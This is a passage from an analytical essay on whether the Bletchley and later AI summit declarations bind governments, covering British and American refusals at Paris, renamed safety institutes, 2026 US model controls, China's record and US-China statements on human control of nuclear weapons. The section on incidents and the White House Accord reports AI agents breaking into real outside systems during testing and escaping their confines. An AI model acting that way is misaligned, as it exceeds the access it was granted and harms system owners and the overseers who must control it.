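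The American position changed more. On 30 October 2023, just before she left for Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that "technology with global impact requires global action". She also promised, in *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023), to build support for new international rules where needed and said no other country could build global consensus as the United States could.

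### What the Paris statement contained

The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, France and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Of the eleven participants in the Seoul Declaration, only Britain and the United States did not sign. The other Bletchley signatories missing from the list are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

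The signatories set six priorities. They wanted to widen access to AI, make it trustworthy, encourage innovation while avoiding concentrated markets, improve jobs, protect the environment and coordinate international governance. Their concrete steps included a platform for AI projects in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on employment.

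Safety took up very little of the text. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons, loss of human control, the safety institutes or the thresholds that ministers had discussed at Seoul.

A government could therefore refuse to sign without going back on anything it had accepted at Bletchley. It might refuse because it still supported Bletchley and thought the new text fell short. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Each government's stated reason for refusing is better evidence of its position on Bletchley than the refusal itself.

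### Britain's reason

A Downing Street spokesman explained the refusal the same day, saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He added that it did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security".

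Ministers kept to this explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2025) told Parliament in March that Britain had worked hard to agree a text but had failed to agree on all of it. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce. Twycross (2025) repeated the two original objections almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords.

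This reply is mainly reinterpretation. The government accepted that states should deal with the dangers of AI together and complained that the statement did too little about them, but it described those dangers in terms of national security. It also appealed to a competing value, "opportunity", although the spokesman did not say which part of the statement threatened it. Rhetorical entrapment and norm theory both predict that a government that had gained prestige from Bletchley would criticise a text as weak rather than dismiss the subject, and the spokesman insisted that Britain had always wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset".

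Britain may also have been following Washington. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, attributes the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found it hard to identify anything in the text the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Trump had also just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Britain wanted to avoid a quarrel.

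Downing Street denied any connection, and so did the minister Alex Norris in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025). The separate agreement on sustainability gives the denial some support, since the United States reportedly objected to the main text partly because of its environmental language. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the refusal could be read as a defence of the Bletchley legacy, given Britain's continued spending on AI safety research.

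The government could have settled much of this by publishing the wording it had asked for, but it does not appear to have done so. Even if its explanation was a pretext, ministers evidently thought that "too weak on security" would sound respectable, which is modest evidence that the norm still mattered in Britain.

### The American reason

The United States gave no official reason for refusing, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a Times report that the United States had wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations.

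If the Times was right, the Americans got only one of the three. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it cites UN resolutions and calls for sustainable AI. The French hosts may not have needed persuading to leave out existential risk, since Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the opening address dismissed it as science fiction.

The closest thing to a public explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, although none of its four main points concerned the statement. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, which he said had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that the future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

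This appeal to a competing value matches the rival norm that a responsible government should win the AI race. Vance also used another of the escape routes from rhetorical entrapment by questioning the motives behind safety rules. He noted that calls for regulation often came from large companies, and said governments should consider whether regulation would benefit the public or only protect those companies from competitors.

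The speech was less an attack on Bletchley than it sounded. Vance's examples of harmful regulation were the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, neither of which was written to control frontier AI. He also wanted allies to help stop adversaries from acquiring "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He evidently believed that some AI was dangerous, but the danger he described depended on who had it. On that view, a state protects itself by staying ahead of its rivals, whereas the shared-risk framing would also give it a reason to help them make their models safe.

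American officials became blunter over the following year. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that he called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in the same speech. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The United States nevertheless went on to endorse the summit's declaration.

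Kratsios openly rejected global governance under central control, which was never part of the Bletchley Declaration. His remark about existential risk comes closer to contradicting the declaration, since the signatories had warned of catastrophic harm. The administration rejected the wider project of international rules that Harris had supported, but no American official seems to have renounced the declaration by name.

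Kratsios made his position as public as he could, whereas audience cost theory would predict a quieter exit. This suggests that the administration expected approval for the position, which fits Dimitrova's argument that rhetorical entrapment fails with leaders who gain nothing at home from upholding a community's values.

| Statement | Type of reason | What predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, February to July 2025: the text is too weak on security and governance | Reinterpretation | Rhetorical entrapment, norm theory |
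| Britain, February 2025: the text does not balance opportunity and security | Competing value | A rival norm |
| Vance, February 2025: regulation would stop AI from developing | Competing value, with an attack on motives | A rival norm; escape from entrapment |
| Kratsios, September 2025 and February 2026: no global governance of AI | Open rejection | Weak audience costs, failed entrapment |

### Whether anyone made them pay

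No government is known to have publicly cited the Bletchley Declaration against the United States or the United Kingdom. President Macron told the summit that AI could not move forward without rules, but he argued this on grounds of innovation and trust. The signatories could easily have cited Bletchley against the two countries, because the statement they signed praised it by name.

France was badly placed to deliver the rebuke because it had moved the summit away from safety. Britain could have replied that the French text left out the risks that mattered most at Bletchley. Other signatories had the same problem because they had accepted that text. Some may have complained in private. At the Security Council in September, other governments expressed concern about the large-scale risks that Kratsios dismissed, but a government can ignore disagreement more easily than a reminder of what it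 signed.

The absence of any such rebuke counts against rhetorical entrapment, though less than it would after a clear breach, because declining to sign a new statement broke no promise. Kratsios's speech gave critics stronger grounds for one, but they do not seem to have used it that way.

The refusal did the British government little political harm. The BBC reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had argued that it put the country's "hard-won credibility" on AI at risk. Members of both houses of Parliament asked questions, including one about damage to Britain's international reputation. Ministers answered with the same few sentences, and nobody resigned or lost a vote over it.

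The government's unfulfilled promise of AI legislation has attracted criticism for longer. Twycross wrote in July 2025 that ministers still intended to introduce it. By May 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an opposition MP was asking where the bill was and presenting its absence as a missed economic opportunity. The minister replied that the government had delivered 75 percent of its AI opportunities plan and that AI was helping to revive productivity. Neither treated the bill as a safety promise Britain had made to other countries.

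Trump faced the opposite pressure. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so keeping it would have meant breaking a promise to his own supporters. Audience costs can work against an international declaration when a new leader has campaigned against the policies that went with it.

### What survived the change of government

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (AILA, *Executive Order on Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This ended the order's reporting requirements for AI developers. Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (Trump, 2025), he made American leadership in AI the aim of federal policy and called for systems free of "engineered social agendas". Agencies then had to look for measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

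Both safety institutes survived under new names.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Announced | 14 February 2025 | 3 June 2025 |
| Main risks studied | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of human control | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Left out | Bias and freedom of speech | Loss of human control does not appear among its tasks |
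| New emphasis | Criminal misuse | Foreign AI systems, and resisting foreign regulation |

The British institute changed less than its new name suggests. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, given three days after the Paris summit, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. His language was much closer to the Bletchley declaration than anything in the Paris statement. He told the institute to test models from every country, including open models.

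In Munich and in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that risks could come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Governments had agreed at the Bletchley summit to support that report. Kyle, whose party was not in power at the time, used it to justify research he could have dropped, which is some of the best evidence that the summit had a lasting influence on British policy.

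However, Kyle spoke of risks to "our people" rather than of a danger common to all states, and he wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI. He said the government could not discuss the test results publicly but would share them with allies. Although Kenya had signed the same declaration, under that policy it would have no assurance of being told that a model on sale there had failed a test.

In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the change by complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the institute kept its central work of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangerous capabilities. It had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and added Google DeepMind,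 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

A hostile government reviewed the institute and chose to keep it. Lutnick gave national security and innovation as his reasons and did not mention the Bletchley or Seoul declarations. The decision would be fairly strong evidence of persistence if the declarations explained it. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits the decision to support from both parties, industry and the public. Internationally, the institute's new task was to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, which is nearly the opposite of what Harris had promised.

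Under the method set out earlier, the survival of testing is only weak evidence that the declarations bind the United States. The security agencies would want testing anyway, so suppose the probability that it would survive is 0.8 if the declarations bind and 0.7 if they do not. An observer who began with a 0.2 probability that they bind should raise it only to 0.22. These figures are invented, but the two survival probabilities would have to be much further apart for the evidence to matter.

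### The American controls of 2026

The administration that had warned against excessive regulation became much more involved in the release of AI models in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order creates a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers. Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and rules out any licensing requirement.

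Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded from these events that the United States had a licensing system in practice.

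None of the summit declarations had called for anything so drastic. Cameron Kerry argued in a separate commentary for the Brookings Institution that the withdrawal also damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. A state that harms its own interests by restricting a valuable model seems to provide the strongest of the eight signs, but this is evidence that a declaration binds only if the state was trying to honour it, and there is no indication of that here.

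The design of the controls suggests a concern with national security. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role, and it is unclear whether the new access arrangements will be connected to CAISI's tests. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they fit the view that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands better than the view that it endangers all states.

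American diplomats took the same position. In June a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Later that month in Washington, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring growth in AI. The administration evidently still saw a use for joint declarations that promoted its own priorities.

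Secrecy makes the new controls less reassuring to other countries. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. A rival cannot treat American testing as a costly signal of restraint if it cannot see what the tests involve or whether a failed test delays a release. Nor can voters punish a failure to carry out tests they know nothing about.

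### Incidents and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The commitments are voluntary, not legally binding, and Euronews headlined its report *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026).

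In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the 31st, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Like the Seoul commitments, the accord now has a deadline that outsiders can check, though hiring an auditor does not in itself give the auditor power to delay a product.

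Incidents explain the accord better than the declarations do. Euronews reported that the accord came amid heavy public and political pressure, as accounts of AI systems escaping their confines accumulated. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents hacked into an Australian government website during testing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Internal safety teams and outside auditors are an obvious response to failures inside the companies.

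The same incidents cannot explain the June measures, because Anthropic did not disclose the first of its cases until 30 July. Growing concern about what new models could do in a cyberattack more likely prompted the executive order, given the agencies the order put in charge and its provisions on software vulnerabilities. The timing does not follow a summit in either case, and officials are not known to have cited Bletchley or Seoul as a reason to act.

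The earlier summits could still have made the accord easier to carry out. Auditors need written commitments to judge a company against, and five of the six companies had signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks. However, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had their frameworks before Seoul, so the summit could have prompted at most two of the five, Meta's and Nvidia's.

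## China, and its joint statement with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons

China's promises are harder to test than American ones because they have not had to survive a change of government. Xi Jinping led the country when it signed the Bletchley Declaration and still does. More useful signs are whether China or the United States gave anything up to honour a joint statement, and whether either cited the other's words to put pressure on it.

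### Which declarations China joined

| Date | Text | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Joined |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joined |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI, proposed by the United States | Co-sponsored |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not join |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity | Proposed it, with US co-sponsorship |
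| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Did not join |
| February 2025 | Paris statement | Joined |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Did not join; nor did the United States |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Joined |

China has tended to join broad texts and stay out of more detailed ones. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement, which described severe risks more precisely. In 2023 it accepted a call to action on military AI, then stayed out of the more concrete blueprint that followed in 2024. China does not appear to have explained why it did not join the ministerial statement. Asked about the blueprint, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was open to working with others and pointed to its own proposals for governing AI.

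### China's own version of shared risk

Xi announced the first of those proposals, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China called AI governance a task for every country, and asked for risk-based testing and for AI to stay under human control. It also objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and to coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its controls on selling AI chips to China the day before the announcement.

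China followed this with a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The plan includes risk assessments, emergency responses and shared information about threats, but much of it concerns infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for developing countries.

At Bletchley, states treated unsafe AI as a shared danger. In its own texts, China adds that states also share an interest in not being shut out of the technology. A government can accept the first idea and still support chip controls, but if it also accepts the second, it cannot easily support them without contradicting itself.

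The Beijing-based World Internet Conference develops the Chinese version of this argument in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The report's contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and a Chinese government research institute, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge was one of its two leaders. They wrote that AI risks cross borders so easily that "no nation can remain unaffected", and criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves countries less able and less willing to cooperate. They supported this criticism by citing two American think tanks, RAND and Brookings, rather than the Bletchley Declaration.

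Chinese officials seem to have made the same choice. In November 2024 Xi told President Biden that countries should "match words with actions", and warned that the United States would damage its image if it kept saying one thing and doing another, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). This was the kind of shaming Schimmelfennig described, but Xi was talking about the whole U.S.-China relationship and did not mention Bletchley. No Chinese official seems to have cited the declaration against American chip controls, nor any American official against China.

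China's reluctance to cite the Bletchley text is understandable, since that text does not mention chips and China's own texts support its case better. But rhetorical entrapment works only with words the target has endorsed. The United States never accepted China's texts, so it can reject them without going back on its word.

### What China has done at home

Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, in April 2025 that China should set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues note that a national emergency plan issued that February had already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They describe the main rules and guidance:

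| Measure | Date | Legal force | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Political content, discrimination, individual rights |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, updated September 2025 | Guidance | Includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI | April 2025 | Recommended standard | 31 risks, including harmful content and unreliable services |
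| Emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | Guidance | Ten types of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding | Monitoring and assessing AI risks |

Under the Interim Measures, companies whose AI services could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release. Most governments at Bletchley had no such power over new models. But the assessors check, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values". China also adopted these rules before Bletchley, so the declaration cannot have caused them.

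Work on catastrophic risk is more recent and mostly voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for developers. A company that follows it adds safeguards when a model approaches a "yellow line", and may have to stop developing or releasing the model if it crosses a "red line", for instance by making biological weapons easier to obtain. That November a government research institute reported testing fifteen models that write software. It judged two high risk, partly because it was concerned that people without expertise could get complete code for an attack.

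China's closest equivalent to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work around the time of the Paris summit. It is a coalition of universities and laboratories that represents China abroad, whereas the British institute is a single state body that tests models. In July 2025 the association hosted a session at which companies updated the industry commitments made in December 2024. The new version calls for more attention to the misuse of frontier AI, and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so the tests can do little to reassure foreigners.

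### Concern, diplomacy or control

This activity has three plausible explanations. Chinese leaders may fear an AI disaster, want to win friends and slow the United States down, or want to control what their own citizens read.

The emergency plans are the best evidence that China's concern is real. They set out what Chinese officials should prepare for, and a government that only wanted to impress foreigners could have relied on speeches. The 2025 update of the safety framework also made preventing a loss of control one of its principles, a danger that has little to do with censorship.

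Diplomatic advantage explains other parts of China's record. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, as Tanner and colleagues report. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, so China would call for caution whether or not it was worried. In the cheap talk model, this is a bias that gives Americans reason to discount China's warnings. China has also presented itself as a partner for developing countries, partly through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

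The binding rules fit the third explanation best. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese measures mainly target harmful content and security problems. They recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risks, which suggests that the current rules don't cover those risks well.

These motives can coexist, and officials who built a system to censor chatbots could also use it to stop a model that helps people make weapons. On this evidence, some concern about disaster is probably real, but China has not yet given up much because of it. The evidence would be much stronger if a regulator held back a profitable, politically harmless model because it had failed a test of whether it could help people make biological weapons.

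### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Each government published its own account of the meeting instead of signing a joint text, but the sentence on nuclear weapons is almost the same in both. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed" the "need to maintain human control over the decision to ...", while the Chinese version uses "stressed".

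The two accounts differ more in the sentences around the nuclear one. The American account adds that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and that both wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account includes neither point and mentions only international cooperation and AI "for good". The nuclear sentence is therefore the only specific restraint on AI that both governments put on record, though it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" and is connected to AI only by the paragraph around it.

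The joint statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could still let AI analyse radar data, warn of an attack or recommend targets. Suppose a president receives a computer warning that missiles will land in ten minutes and has no time to check it. The president would still make the decision, as promised, but would depend almost entirely on the computer. American policy had been stricter since 2022, requiring a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions.

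The promise therefore required the United States to give up almost nothing. The Biden administration had repeated its policy only weeks earlier, when it issued a memorandum on AI and national security (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the statement did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons (Free Malaysia Today, 2024, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*).

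China gave up slightly more. It had never made such a statement before, as MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to make one. By agreeing, China gave the United States something it had asked for and became a little less ambiguous about its own nuclear forces. But China did not accept inspections or reveal how its command system works, and it is not known to have changed any weapon or procedure.

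A nonbinding statement could still be useful here, because neither country gains if the other's computer starts a war by mistake. If each believes that humans remain in control of the other's nuclear weapons, each has less reason to keep its own forces ready to fire at the first sign of an attack. Their interests are much closer on this question than on who should lead in AI.

However, they are not identical. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want retaliation to go ahead without them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter, for that purpose. The temptation is greater for the country with the smaller arsenal, which here is China. A Chinese government planning such a system might have made the same statement in Lima, and the United States would have had no way to tell that it was planning one.

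### Whether later governments reaffirmed it

In June 2026 President Trump rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. He also ordered an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. The American commitment to human control remained, because Congress had included the principle in the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024.

Trump and Xi then reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The public account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear strike would count as a major operation, but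 Bessent did not single out nuclear weapons, nor did he say what else would count or what a human must do to be "involved". As Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

The agreement is fairly good evidence that the principle persisted, since an administration that had rejected global governance of AI and discarded much of Biden's policy still agreed with China on a similar principle. It is weaker evidence that the Lima statement led the administration to do so. Bessent did not present the agreement as a continuation of Biden's, and American commanders have their own reasons to want control of their weapons.

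The United States has been less willing to accept the principle from the United Nations. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems, and the United States voted against it. That vote did not break the promise made in Lima, because the resolution concerned command and communications as a whole, and a government can insist on human control of the final decision while refusing outside advice about the rest. But a state that wanted to turn a bilateral statement into a general norm would have had good reason to support the resolution, or at least abstain.

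### Chips, money and computing power

While they were making these statements, both governments were also trying to get ahead. American chip controls on China date from October 2022, and several later rounds came within days or weeks of a statement about shared risk:

| Statement or meeting | American chip controls |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Tighter limits on AI chips, 17 October 2023 |
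| Lima statement, 16 November 2024 | Limits on advanced memory chips and chipmaking tools, 2 December 2024 |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | Further limits, including on remote access to chips, 16 November 2026 |

China answered the December 2024 controls within a day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

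The United States has also loosened its policy on chip exports. Trump cancelled a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to much of the world, and in December 2025 he decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer a leading one. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built up its own industry.

The latest controls target a gap in the earlier ones that let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries without importing any chips. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department's new restrictions also cover advanced chips in those data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

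Both states have also spent heavily on their chip industries. China set up a 344 billion yuan fund (about $47 billion) in May 2024, the month its diplomats first met American officials for talks on AI. The United States had set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise chip factories. Quartz (2026) reported that by the summer of 2026 American officials were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese officials were discussing restricting foreign access to China's best models.

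None of this meets the test for cost. American companies lose sales because of the chip controls, but the government accepts that loss to weaken a rival rather than to honour a declaration.

### Why racing does not settle the question

A declaration can change what a state does without stopping it from racing, so the chip controls don't prove that the declarations had no effect. Suppose a government would have spent 100 on making AI more powerful and 1 on making it safer. If a declaration leads it to spend 3 on safety and still 100 on power, its spending on safety has tripled, even though the race looks the same from outside.

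The Bletchley signatories also never promised to slow down or to share chips, so racing is nearly as likely if the declaration binds them as if it does not. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99 respectively, an observer who began with a 0.2 probability that the declaration binds should lower it only to about 0.19 after seeing them race. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but any realistic pair would give a similar result.

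States have restrained themselves in one area before while competing in others. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Both stopped those tests, even as they went on building thousands of warheads.

Racing can still undermine a declaration indirectly. Each new round of controls gives China a reason to think that American talk of safety is a tactic, and state media already interpret it that way. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the leaders met in September 2026, Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Remarks like these give each side less reason to expect restraint from the other.

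### The government talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans described the talks as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese as "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In August, China's account of a meeting between Sullivan and Wang Yi, its top diplomat, indicated that a second round would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. No second round is known to have taken place before Biden left office.

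The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first trip to China by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). On 19 May the Chinese government announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026) had described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted solely to AI since Trump returned to office, in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

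During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments promised to continue their dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that they announced these promises in almost identical words, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both promises.

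The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi used the visit to urge safeguards, while Trump resisted curbs. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

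Bessent was more ambitious than his president. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be the closest they have come to carrying out the cooperation described in the Bletchley Declaration, although Bessent did not refer to it.

An analysis from Fudan University welcomes the trade negotiators' role in running these talks because they meet often and have a stable relationship, but expects them to concentrate on subjects close to trade, such as export controls. The two governments could then trade safety promises for lower tariffs, and any later compliance would be evidence of bargaining more than of a norm. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies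 able to evaluate models and act on what they find.

The incident channel could eventually supply better evidence than any of the statements, because a government that reports an accident admits a failure to its main rival and may reveal what its models can do. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, so both knew what required a warning. The United States and China have not published an equivalent trigger for the AI channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

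A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident could be just as embarrassing. American models have already broken into outside companies' systems during tests, and if the next company were Chinese, the United States would have to decide whether to warn China before the company found out.

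## How far the commitment to AI safety has spread among other states

An understanding between the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier AI, but a norm also depends on what other governments expect. The number of countries endorsing the AI summit declarations rose from 28 at Bletchley in 2023 to 89 at New Delhi in February 2026. This increase is progress only if the later signatories agreed to at least as much as the earlier ones.

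### What every UN member has accepted

The widest agreement came early, in two UN General Assembly resolutions in 2024. On 21 March the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140. Both passed without a vote, so none of the 193 members formally objected.

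The American resolution contains a firmer clause than any in the Bletchley Declaration. Members called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. But each government decides which risks are undue, and the resolution doesn't mention catastrophic harm or a loss of human control. The Chinese resolution is mostly about training, infrastructure and access. Both resolutions leave out military AI, which probably made consensus easier.

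In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe the meeting as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking suggests that governments' most widely shared concern is that they will be left behind, though a government that wants more AI can still worry about its dangers.

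The panel has at least given all of them the same evidence. It reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the findings. The panel has a three-year remit, but the dialogue has only one more session, in New York in May 2027, unless the Assembly renews it.

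### Military AI and the shrinking list of signatories

Governments have also negotiated several texts on military AI, most of them at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States launched a separate Political Declaration at the first of these summits.

| Text | Countries | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Joined | Joined | Absent |
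| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Led | Absent | Absent |
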